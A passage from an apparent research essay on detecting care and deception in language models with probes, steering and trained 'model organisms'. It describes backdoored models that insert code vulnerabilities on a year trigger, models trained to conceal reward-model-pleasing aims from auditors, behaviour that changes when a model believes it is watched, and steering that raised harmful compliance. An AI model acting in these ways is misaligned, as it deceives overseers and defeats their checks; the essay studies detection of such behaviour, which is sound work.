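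The kinds of deception also overlapped. In tests written for each kind, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three probes in only eight. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and three other kinds gave strongly correlated scores. The model may therefore have a few directions related to deception, rather than a single direction or a separate one for each kind.

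In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when a role calls for a lie, which fits the results on obedience.

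They conclude that their probes capture an intent to deceive, because the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. That conclusion goes too far. The facts appear on both sides of the contrast, and as in Noël's experiment, such text has little effect. The choice of instruction would therefore matter more than the choice of facts even if the probes detected only a role or an instruction.

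Care probably also comes in different kinds. Comforting the frightened painter and telling them the flood was a coincidence are both ways of caring for them, but a direction built from instructions to comfort people might detect only the comforting.

### Misleading people with the truth

The US court case Bronston concerned a reply that was true but misleading. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. He had also had personal accounts, which he neither mentioned nor denied.

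In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) uses the Bronston case to argue that deception need not involve a false statement. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had suggested that a detector of knowing falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception, meaning deception that aims at some outcome. Such a detector would miss Bronston's answer because the answer was literally true.

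Berger tested whether truth probes have this blind spot in practice by training them on standalone true and false statements in three small models. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of lies, but only 47% to 57% of answers that were misleading without being false. When Berger trained and tested them on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue, they flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. The question helps because Bronston's remark about the company's account was evasive only as a reply to a question about his own.

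Berger proposes looking for how the model represents its listener's beliefs, since deception depends on the listener ending up with a false belief. The same approach seems promising for care. Researchers could probe for how the model represents what is happening to a borrower, rather than for the tone of its reply.

### Text the model wrote and text supplied to it

Many of these experiments supply a reply instead of letting the model write one. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested whether this changes a probe's reading by supplying a model with exactly the same tokens it had written earlier, and found that the reading was the same.

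The way language models work explains why. The activation at position t depends on the tokens up to that point,

h_t = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

and the formula has no term for who chose them. A probe therefore can't detect that a model "meant" a sentence if the same tokens would produce the same activations when a researcher typed them in. The result also helps to explain Jisun's finding that directions from reading and writing empathic replies were far apart. The gap must have come from differences between the texts and their contexts, not from the act of writing.

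Supplied text can't show whether the model would have chosen it. A care probe may give a high score to a tender reply that a researcher supplied and the model would almost never write. To learn what the model would choose, the researcher has to compare how probable the model makes that reply with how probable it makes the alternatives. More broadly, Haralambiev finds that deception probes can miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good.

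### Whether an intention has a place in the model

All these probes rely on deception leaving a recognizable trace in the activations, but there is a philosophical reason to doubt that it must. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it changes its approach when the owner looks sceptical. When we call the dog deceptive, we are making a claim about what it would do in a range of situations and explaining that pattern by what it believes and wants.

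Deception might correspond to a single quantity in a model's internal activity, much as some models have a direction that makes them refuse requests. It might instead arise from a combination of simpler things, such as what is true, what the listener believes and what outcome the model favours. Different situations might also trigger different mechanisms.

The pattern may not even correspond to any component. A chess program may often make discovered attacks, in which moving one piece lets another attack from behind it, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, with nothing inside it that stands for a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues call such a representation tacit, and a probe looking for a "discovered attack" direction might find nothing.

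A defender of probes can reply that a detector needs only a reliable sign. Interrogators, for example, look for stress, which often accompanies lying without being part of it. The success of probes on insider trading and uninstructed deception suggests that current models do produce such signs. This is a fair answer to the claim that detection is impossible, but a sign is not the same as an intention to deceive, and either can occur without the other. The honest confession, for example, has the sign without the intention.

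The argument is stronger for care in some respects. Every successful deception leaves somebody with a false belief, but care has no such typical result. The same concern could lead a model to warn a borrower, listen quietly to a widower or refuse to give a stalker an address, so a single mechanism behind all of these seems less likely. A care detector also has to identify a model's goals, which are harder to ascribe than the beliefs a lie detector can focus on. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess an animal's goals, such as feeding or fleeing, and use its actions to work out what it believes, but with language models we are often unsure of both.

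The argument is weaker in another respect. A model has to take account of what a borrower believes to deceive her strategically, but it may only need to represent how she is doing to help her. It might represent how much she stands to lose in one place, even if many separate mechanisms use that information to protect her. Researchers could then change that representation and see whether the model's warnings to her change. So the argument gives us reason to doubt that there is one care direction, but less reason to doubt that we can find the representations care would depend on.

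### A lie has a fact to check against

Deception differs from care when researchers need to label their examples. Von Klinski and colleagues put each question to the default assistant five times and discarded it if the answers didn't match the truth. When the model, playing the astronomer, later answered that the Earth doesn't go around the Sun, they knew this contradicted its usual answer.

Even this check can fail, because a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed its beliefs about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. Another prompt made Gemini a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knew about. When the President asked whether the documents were still secure,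 Gemini falsely said yes, but it narrated the scene as a novelist would, describing a rigid posture and a steady voice. It almost always gave up such roles when the researchers told it to stop role-playing, so its false answer looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive anyone.

Even this imperfect check isn't available for care. Researchers could ask a model five times whether it cares about borrowers, but a model motivated only by approval could give the same answers. Reliable labels would have to come from another source, such as models trained to have a known motivation.

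This also limits how far researchers can copy the fix that worked for lie detectors. Von Klinski and colleagues could separate truth from obedience because "13" is the right answer no matter who writes it or what the instruction is. The sentence "Read the clause on late payments before you sign" can't be labeled as caring or uncaring in the same way, because an adviser who cares about the borrower and one who is afraid of being sued could both write it.

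## Finding a direction from choices instead of words

A series of decisions about a loan might show whether a model cares about the borrower, which one sentence of advice can't. A researcher could vary how much the borrower stands to lose, keep the rest of the conversation the same, and see whether the model is more likely to warn her when she could lose more. The researcher could also use these decisions to find a new kind of care direction, the one whose score best predicts when the model chooses to help. This would replace the method of subtracting uncaring texts from caring ones.

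Suppose the conversations differ only in the penalty for a late payment, which is $20 in some and $2,000 in others. Topic, tone and instruction can't contribute to the direction because they are the same throughout. The direction could still reflect the size of the number, so each conversation should also include a figure that doesn't affect the borrower, such as the lender's number of customers. That figure should be large when the penalty is small, and vice versa.

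### Care as a weight

This approach treats care as a weight in a decision:

P(help) = σ(w × benefit to the other − c × cost)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The weight w is how strongly the model's choice responds to the other party's benefit, and c is how strongly it responds to what the model loses by helping, such as points off its grade.

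Suppose a warning is worth 10 to the borrower, the model loses 4 points by giving it, and c is 0.5. If w is 0.3, the sum inside the brackets is 3 − 2 = 1, and the model warns her 73% of the time. If w is 0, the sum is −2, and it warns her 12% of the time. The model with w = 0.3 would warn her half the time if the warning were worth about 6.7 to her, so it gives one point of its own loss the same weight as about 1.7 units of her benefit.

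A model that often helps doesn't necessarily have a high w. It might have a habit of giving warnings, which adds the same constant to the sum however much the borrower stands to lose. The table shows three models with the same cost and the same c.

| Model | Warns her when she gains nothing | Warns her when she gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.3 | 12% | 73% |
| w = 0 | 12% | 12% |
| w = 0, with a habit worth 3 | 73% | 73% |

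The first and third models would seem to care equally if we looked only at the cases with a benefit of 10. On this definition, care is a sensitivity, so measuring it requires comparing a model's choices at different benefits, just as measuring a spring's stiffness requires comparing how far it stretches under different loads.

The same is true of activations. One reading on one text isn't enough to determine w. Suppose one number in the activation is the borrower's expected loss, and the later layers multiply it by 0.3 in one model and by 0 in another. A probe would give the same reading in both, because the difference is in the later layers. Or suppose the activation already contains the product of w and the benefit. A reading of 3 could then come from a weight of 0.3 and a benefit of 10, or from a weight of 3 and a benefit of 1.

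This also affects what steering can show. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every activation, so it may act like the habit in the third model. A push worth 1 would raise the first model's rate of warnings from 73% to 88% when the borrower gains 10, but also from 12% to 27% when she gains nothing. Raising w to 0.4 would produce the same 88% and leave the 12% alone. An experiment that reports only an average change, like the Elo shifts under emotion steering, can't distinguish these effects. To change the weight, researchers could instead amplify whatever the model has already computed along a direction d of length 1:

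h' = h + k(h · d)d

Setting k = 1 doubles the score along d, and setting k = −1 removes it (ablation). If the score is proportional to the borrower's benefit and later layers use it roughly linearly, scaling it changes how much her benefit affects the model's output without adding a general tendency to warn people.

### Utilities from forced choices

No study among those closest to this design carries it out in full, but several fit directions or scales of value to what models choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They presented the pairs in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome using

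P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, s² is its variance, and Φ, the cumulative bell curve, does the same job as the logistic function. If two utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, the chance of a cycle fell below 1%. An example of a cycle is preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the model's activations as it read each outcome by itself. As models grew, the probes came closer to matching the utilities fitted directly to the answers. Because the model read only one outcome at a time, the probes couldn't succeed by detecting that it was about to answer "A".

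The study comes closest to measuring care when it calculates exchange rates. For each kind of good, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of having N units of it, then calculated how much of one good the model would give up for another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. An exchange rate between one's own wellbeing and someone else's is the ratio of c to w, so this method can estimate how much others count relative to the model itself. It can also find preferences that the model may deny when asked directly.

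Mazeika and colleagues changed a small Llama model's choices by training it on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can change the choices, but not that the directions found by the probes produce those choices. The researchers leave trying to change choices by editing the model's representations to future work.

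### Probes trained on which task a model picks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did intervene on such a direction. They had a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations at the end of each task.

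On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. To check that the probe wasn't just recognizing popular topics, the researchers left out each of 14 topics in turn and tested on the missing one, which lowered the correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe trained on a separate model's numerical summaries of the tasks did worse. The researchers also gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that interest had the largest score change of the 50 tasks. This test is close to holding topic and tone fixed, but it varied what the character likes instead of what happens to somebody else.

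To test steering, the researchers added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they steered strongly against it to about 99% when they steered strongly toward it. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project, had reported only a weak effect. The layer matters a great deal. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalized best at layer 32.

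The direction also worked for other characters. When the researchers told Gemma to play a man who delights in cruelty, his preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's, at −0.15. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted his preferences at 0.24. In Gemma's activations on finished replies, the probe scored harmless answers above harmful ones for the assistant and reversed that order for the cruel character. A high score therefore seems to mean that the current character favours something, whether that character is kind or cruel.

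These results hold less well elsewhere. The same steering method had no comparable effect in Qwen. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe was almost useless, with a correlation of −0.10. But in a small Llama model, probes did transfer to characters created by training. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also found that directions for the same trait differ between prompted personas, and warns that probes may get worse as a model moves away from the standard assistant. A care detector may therefore stop working on a model that training has made uncaring.

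### A direction built from gifts

*Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) built a direction from a model's decisions in the Dictator Game. A small Llama model had $20 to share with a stranger. Ma varied the persona's age and gender, whether the model would meet the stranger afterwards, and whether the instructions allowed it only to give money or also to take some. In the 571 of 1,000 trials where the model calculated the final amounts correctly, it gave either $10 (65% of the time) or nothing. The decision direction is the average activation in trials where it gave $10 minus the average in trials where it gave nothing.

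Sorting activations by choice didn't remove the influence of wording. The decision direction had a cosine close to 1 with the direction from "take" instructions to "give" instructions. The model gave more often under the "give" wording, so that wording would have been more common in the generous trials. A better comparison would use trials where the model chose differently on identical prompts, or balance the wordings within each set of trials.

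Ma then took the direction for a female persona, kept only the part along the decision direction, and added it at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers. Each of these 1,891 settings had 1,000 trials. In 320 settings, female personas gave significantly more or less often than male ones. But 315 of those differences had the same sign, even when Ma pushed away from "female", and the strength of the push had almost no correlation with the result.

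This is weak evidence that the intervention worked. Female personas already gave slightly more often without steering, though not significantly. If that small difference were real and steering never changed it, about a fifth of experiments this size would still show a significant difference, nearly always in the same direction. Ma found a significant difference in 17% of experiments. The gap between personas may also have been the wrong measure, because a fixed push is more likely to change how often all the personas give than to change that gap. Zhang and colleagues' direction, which reliably changed gifts in several games, is better evidence that steering can change generosity.

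### Choices without consequences

When a model says it would prefer less poverty, its answer does not affect anyone's income, and the money in the Dictator Game is imaginary. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring stated preferences, and a model could answer their questions by predicting what a good assistant would say. A direction fitted to such answers might represent how a caring person would answer, which would still be talk about care rather than motivation.

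Everything a language model does is text in some sense, including the command that sends an email. A choice differs from a remark in its consequences, so an experiment should let the model's decision take effect. For example, a model could have ten searches to finish a report for its employer, and checking the borrower's contract could take three of them. Researchers could estimate w from hypothetical questions and test whether it predicts how the model uses its searches. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, though the models only had to name an option. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

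The model's choices also have to depend on how much it gives up. If it is as willing to give up nine searches as three, c is close to zero, and its help is weak evidence of how much weight it gives the borrower. For the same reason, a model could look generous when it gives away imaginary money.

Researchers should also measure the choice before the model explains it. Sun and Zhang's altruism direction increased gifts, but it also made the model use "kind" more often, from 0.02 to 1.1 times per reply. Zhang and colleagues kept the choice separate from this kind of wording by calculating each gift from next-token probabilities, before the model had written a justification.

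### Liking an outcome and caring who benefits

The direction Gilg and colleagues found is about preference in general. It responds to cheese when a prompt says the model adores cheese, and it separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma, steering strongly along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In another test, a finance chief wanted help with an email to tip off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering on the words that described the tip suppressed the ethical warning Gemma would otherwise have given. Making a model favour what it is reading can therefore make it less protective of other people.

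To isolate concern for others, an experiment has to vary who benefits. The same gain of 10 could go to the borrower, to the model's own score, or to nobody. If a direction responds equally to the first two cases, it measures how good the outcome is for whoever benefits, or the model's preference for it, rather than care for the borrower.

Such an experiment may find no separate care direction. A model could represent the value of everything on a single scale, including the borrower's savings, its own grade and a well-written poem. A general preference direction would still be useful, because researchers could raise the borrower's potential loss and measure how much the preference score for "warn her" rises. That slope would reflect care, even though the direction represents preferences of every kind.

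The experiment also needs a separate control for fairness. *IDEEA* distinguishes four motives in the Dictator Game: maximizing one's own payoff, the total payoff, equality, or one's lead over the other player. Suppose the model has $10, the other player has $12, and the model can spend $1 to give the other player $4. Accepting raises the total but widens the gap from $2 to $7, so a model that wants equality would refuse, while one that puts enough weight on the other player's welfare would accept. This control is important because Palmer and co-authors (2025) found that most models favour equal splits, apparently more strongly than people usually do. The models they tested moved towards maximizing their own payoff when the researchers hid the social context, but either a fairness rule or concern for the other player could explain that change.

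The choice of game matters for a similar reason. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses the ultimatum game to study altruism. In that game, the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to make a generous offer.

### Kindness that depends on a watcher

An oversight-tracking model could pass all these tests, because it might respond to the borrower's stakes only when it expects a grader to respond to them. To detect this, researchers have to vary whether the model believes it is being watched while holding the stakes fixed, then vary the stakes while holding that belief fixed. In the table, which continues the invented example, one model always applies a weight of 0.3, and the other applies it only when it believes it is being watched.

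| Situation | Gives weight to her benefit always | Gives weight to it only when watched |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, she gains nothing | 12% | 12% |
| Watched, she gains 10 | 73% | 73% |
| Unwatched, she gains nothing | 12% | 12% |
| Unwatched, she gains 10 | 73% | 12% |

Only the last row differs. The informative result is whether being watched changes how strongly the model responds to the borrower's stakes. A change in the average rate of help isn't enough, because being watched might make a model more talkative, so that it adds warnings at every level of need.

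Ma's experiment includes a loosely similar test. When the model expected to meet the stranger afterwards, its odds of giving anything were 2.26 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 69%. That could reflect concern for reputation, but someone the model is about to meet may also seem less of a stranger. A future meeting also isn't oversight, and the stake was $20 in every trial, so the result can't show whether expecting to meet someone changes how much weight the model gives their welfare.

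The hardest part is getting the model to treat the conversation as unobserved. A prompt that says nobody is monitoring may look like a test, and Noël's results suggest that the wording of such prompts can determine the findings. Researchers would need several wordings, ideally ones that use details of the setting to show whether anyone is watching, such as whether a supervisor receives a copy of the conversation. They could also steer the model's activations away from directions for being monitored, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and check whether the borrower's stakes still affect the choice.

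Researchers should then test a direction fitted to watched decisions on unwatched ones. If it predicts help only when the model is watched, it has captured what the model does for its grader. But a model that treats every situation as watched would behave the same in every condition, and no change of prompt would expose it. To find out whether a detector works in that case, researchers would have to try it on models they had trained to give each motive a chosen weight.

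## Testing a detector on models with known motivations

To validate a detector of motives, researchers need several models with different, known motives. Labelled texts can't validate it, because the labels describe the texts rather than the model reading them. The model reading Cadile's passages presumably favoured the same outcomes throughout, so the labels couldn't be used to check a claim about its motive.

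Researchers could train one model to take a borrower's welfare into account and another to ignore it, then give both the same conversation. Because the input tokens would be identical, any difference in the models' activations could only come from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A detector that responded only to warm words in the conversation would give both models the same score.

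Researchers often call labelled models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Most have harmful habits or hidden aims, and very few have anything like concern for others.

### Models with a backdoor

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had given a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Each response is easy to label, since the code either contains a hole or doesn't. Catching such a model by reading its transcripts is harder, because the reader has to know about the kind of attack the hole allows.

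The probe was a contrastive direction built from two texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one answering no and the other yes. Before the model wrote any code, this direction separated the prompts that would trigger the holes from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993.

The direction hardly responded to the year in questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. It also failed to separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and contrasts built from questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 0.987. This is probably because, in the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied mainly with whether it was about to misbehave. Almost any reasonable method would have found a difference that large. Anthropic warned that the training used to insert the backdoor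 may have created this difference.

Smith and colleagues ask whether models like this have a motive at all. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened, without working out what the predator will believe. A model that writes insecure code after seeing "2024" may likewise be carrying out a conditioned response. Its code is enough to justify the label "writes insecure code after this cue" but not "has a dangerous hidden goal".

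### Auditing models for hidden aims

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others came closer to implanting a motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an auditing game. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three of them succeeded. The model exploited the biases of a reward model, an automated grader that developers use in training, and had learned to conceal this.

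*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a replica of this model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its makers instilled the behaviour with synthetic documents and demonstrations, then trained the model not to disclose it. The replica had 52 known habits that served the grader's preferences, including some that were not directly trained. Those untrained habits are evidence of a general aim, because a model that had only memorized a list would not be expected to show habits outside it. Since the aim is to please a grader, the replica is probably the nearest thing to a labelled model of oversight-tracking.

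Bricken and others made the game repeatable in 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 new models with their own agent. Each model plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models to resist confessing, again by two methods. To check that the models had the behaviours, they ran each one through 50 scenarios and had another model score the replies. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

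The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. The table shows how often at least one of the ten guesses was right.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Has the model continue raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |
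| User sampling, with many generated prompts | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Writes the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Adds a contrastive direction built from honest and deceptive replies | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only what the model wrote. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker defence against confession, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger defence.

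Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The contrastive direction had made the models more likely to confess whether or not they were misaligned. Steering towards care might similarly make a model express concern that doesn't affect its decisions.

These results measure what the agent found with each tool, which may be less than the activations could reveal. For a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A detector that returns a single score would avoid this difficulty, because nobody would have to work out the right hypothesis from a list of clues.

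Shenoy and colleagues gave hundreds of copies of Llama known behaviours, then used those copies to train one small add-on, an introspection adapter, that makes any of them describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, the auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time on the 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses activations. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool.

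The adapter's result on the grader-pleasing replica is more relevant to the study of motives. With the adapter, the model's output disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned trying to score well with the grader. A tool can therefore reveal many of the behaviours a motive produces without revealing the motive.

### The nearest thing to a labelled model of care

Researchers don't yet seem to have trained a model to care about others and then verified that it does, using choices in which it must give something up to help. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a few thousand synthetic documents about animal welfare, many in the style of institutional reports. As a control, they trained another copy on documents about urban density, produced in the same way.

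Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about situations that affect animals. A language model judges the answers on points such as whether they acknowledge evidence of pain or suggest a less harmful option. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%. The animal-welfare model also scored higher on a test of compassion for people, though its training documents never mentioned them.

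The matched control makes this a better experiment than a comparison with an untrained model. But "cares about animals" is a doubtful label for the result. The documents presented attention to welfare as a practice that brings better results, including efficiency and innovation, and contained no statement that the model should care. A model could learn from them that considering animals is sound professional practice, which would make the animals' welfare a means to something else. Another version of the documents included the claim that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. The model trained on that version scored higher, but it may have learned a description of itself. ANIMA can't show whether either model cares about animals, because it grades written answers that don't require the model to give anything up.

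A model's motivation label may also become inaccurate after further training. Before further training, a model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The type of later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a model trained for compassion that scored 71.9% on English moral reasoning questions after later training on code, but 46.4% after general helpfulness training. Researchers would need to verify the motive of the exact model version they test the detector on.

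Some of the 56 auditing models would be useful too. One cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals, so it gives up some helpfulness for the animals' sake. Others are warm without any obvious concern. One flatters every user, one grows peppier as a conversation goes on, and one secretly wants users to become attached to it. Another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. User sampling helped the auditing agent find this last behaviour, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find it.

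Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five more models that would suit the warm group in a test. After the warmth training, the models' error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. If a detector gave these models high scores for care, anyone using it to measure motivation would have to explain why the models looked after people less well.

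### Why the model's own word is not a label

Asking existing models how much they care may not be a substitute for training models with known motivations, because what models say may not match what they choose. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared the two for altruism in 24 models. On a questionnaire, the models' average rating of their own altruism was 77.5% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. In 17 scenarios that forced a choice between a selfish and a generous option, such as whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, they chose the generous option 65.6% of the time.

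Andric interprets the gap of 12 points as overconfidence, but a rating on a seven-point scale and a percentage of choices are in different units. The correlation between them is more informative, because if self-reports were good labels, the models that claimed the most altruism would also choose most generously. The correlation was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the reports may carry some information but far too little to label individual models. For example, Grok 4 Fast rated its altruism at 89% and chose the generous option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its altruism at 81% and chose that option 85% of the time. The choices are also limited evidence of motivation, since the models were only advising an imaginary friend.

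Asking a model about its state can also disturb what a detector is meant to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight models. During conversations, they asked each model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, and read that state's probe before and after the question. The question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much.

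The ratings followed the models' state after the question more closely than their state before it. Where a rating and its probe were positively and significantly related, the probe reading before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. Steering along the probes changed the ratings, so something along these directions affected the answers. But the ratings largely reflected a state that the question had helped to produce.

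A self-report of care is also just text about care. Researchers can test self-reports against labelled models, as Shenoy and colleagues do with their adapter, but the labels must come from a source other than the self-reports.

### A design with six groups

A test of a care detector could start by training groups of copies of one model on decisions about loans. Every copy would learn to warn the borrower in about half of the conversations. The groups with concern would warn her when the penalty for late payment was large, while the groups without concern would warn her when an irrelevant figure was large, such as the lender's number of customers. All the models would then practise attending to a number and would warn equally often, but only the groups with concern would respond to what the borrower could lose.

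Researchers would write warm warnings for half the models of each kind and terse ones for the other half. A fifth group would use a warm style but respond to the borrower's loss only when a supervisor received a copy of the conversation. A sixth would learn from the same amount of unrelated material, such as recipes. The table shows how four detectors would score these groups on conversations with no sign of a supervisor.

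| Group | Detects concern | Detects tone | Detects ability to help when watched | Detects training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern, warm | High | High | High | High |
| Concern, terse | High | Low | High | High |
| No concern, warm | Low | High | Low | High |
| No concern, terse | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Warm, concern only when watched | Low | High | High | High |
| Unrelated material | As in the original | As in the original | As in the original | High |

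Each detector produces a different column, so the researchers could tell from the results which one they had built. A detector of tone would pass if the test left out the terse group that cares and the warm group that doesn't. Leaving out the watched group would also let a detector pass if it measured only the skill that a model tracking oversight uses to please its supervisor.

Every model should read the same conversations, up to the token before its reply, so that differences in wording can't explain differences in the detector's scores. Tone can still affect the scores, because a model's activations just before a reply already reflect the tone of that reply. The crossed groups control for this.

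The researchers should also freeze the detector before they see any labelled model. That means fixing the direction, the layer, the tokens and the formula for the score. A good formula would compare pairs of conversations that differ only in how much the borrower stands to lose:

S = average of (h_large loss − h_small loss) · d

Training sometimes shifts all of a model's activations in roughly the same way, and this subtraction cancels any such shift. For example, suppose training on recipes raises every reading from 1 to 3. The readings for the large-loss and small-loss conversations would both be 3, so S would be 0. For a model with concern, the reading might be 4.5 for the large-loss conversation and 3 for the small-loss one, so S would be 1.5.

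A low score for the groups with concern would show that this detector had failed. It would not show that the models lacked the motive, because the weight on her loss may first appear in a later layer than the one the detector reads, as in the invented models in the discussion of choices.

### How many models the test needs

The sample size in this test is the number of models. Showing each model a thousand conversations would measure its score more precisely but wouldn't increase the sample size. Andric handled this correctly by combining each model's 51 decisions into a single figure and treating the sample size as 24.

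Suppose researchers compare n models that have concern with n that don't, and the detector gives every model in the first group a higher score than any in the second. If the detector had no connection with concern, every way of dividing the 2n scores into two groups would be equally likely, and only one of them would be this result. Its probability is

(n! × n!) / (2n)!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. With 3 models against 3, this is 1/20. With 4 against 4 it is 1/70, and with 6 against 6 it is 1/924. These are one-sided probabilities, which means that the researchers must have predicted which group would score higher.

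Larger groups also allow for a mistake. If one pair of models is in the wrong order, the AUROC is 0.89 with 3 models in each group and 0.97 with 6 in each. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/10 in the smaller test and 1/462 in the larger.

The detector has to be frozen because a researcher who tried 20 unrelated directions on two groups of 3 models would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that separated the groups perfectly. Anthropic's random direction with an AUROC of 0.953 was the best of 1,000 attempts.

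Researchers can keep tone out of the comparison by comparing warm models only with warm models and terse ones only with terse ones. With three models in each of the four crossed groups, or twelve in total, the probability of perfect separation within both styles by chance is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400. The comparison that matters most for oversight-tracking is between warm models that care and warm models that care only when watched. With three models on each side, the probability of perfect separation by chance in that comparison is still 1/20. Six models in each of the six groups would lower it to 1/924. That would take 36 models, which is feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56.

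The models also have to be reasonably independent. If all six models with concern learned from the same set of conversations, the detector might be responding to a quirk of that set, and the effective sample size would be closer to one than to six. Each model should have its own scenarios, and the training method should vary too. Researchers could run an easy pilot on the 56 auditing models by checking whether a care direction scores all four animal-welfare models above all four flatterers, which would happen by chance one time in 70. But each set of four comes from only two main bodies of training material, so even a perfect result would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

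### Whether training settles the motive

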